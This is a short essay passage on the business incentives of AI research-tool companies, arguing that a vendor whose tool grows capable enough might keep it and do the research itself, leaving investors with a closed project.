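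A company that sells research tools could still become more like UberTool later. Suppose a drug company would pay $1 million to use a tool that adds $10 million to the value of its research. If the tool improved until it could do nearly all of the research without the drug company's scientists, the tool's owner might earn more by keeping it and developing the drugs itself. The large laboratories already have this kind of incentive, which may be one reason they restrict what outsiders can do with their models. If a tool company did this, its investors would own part of a closed project and would again have to worry about whether it would pay them and whom it might harm.
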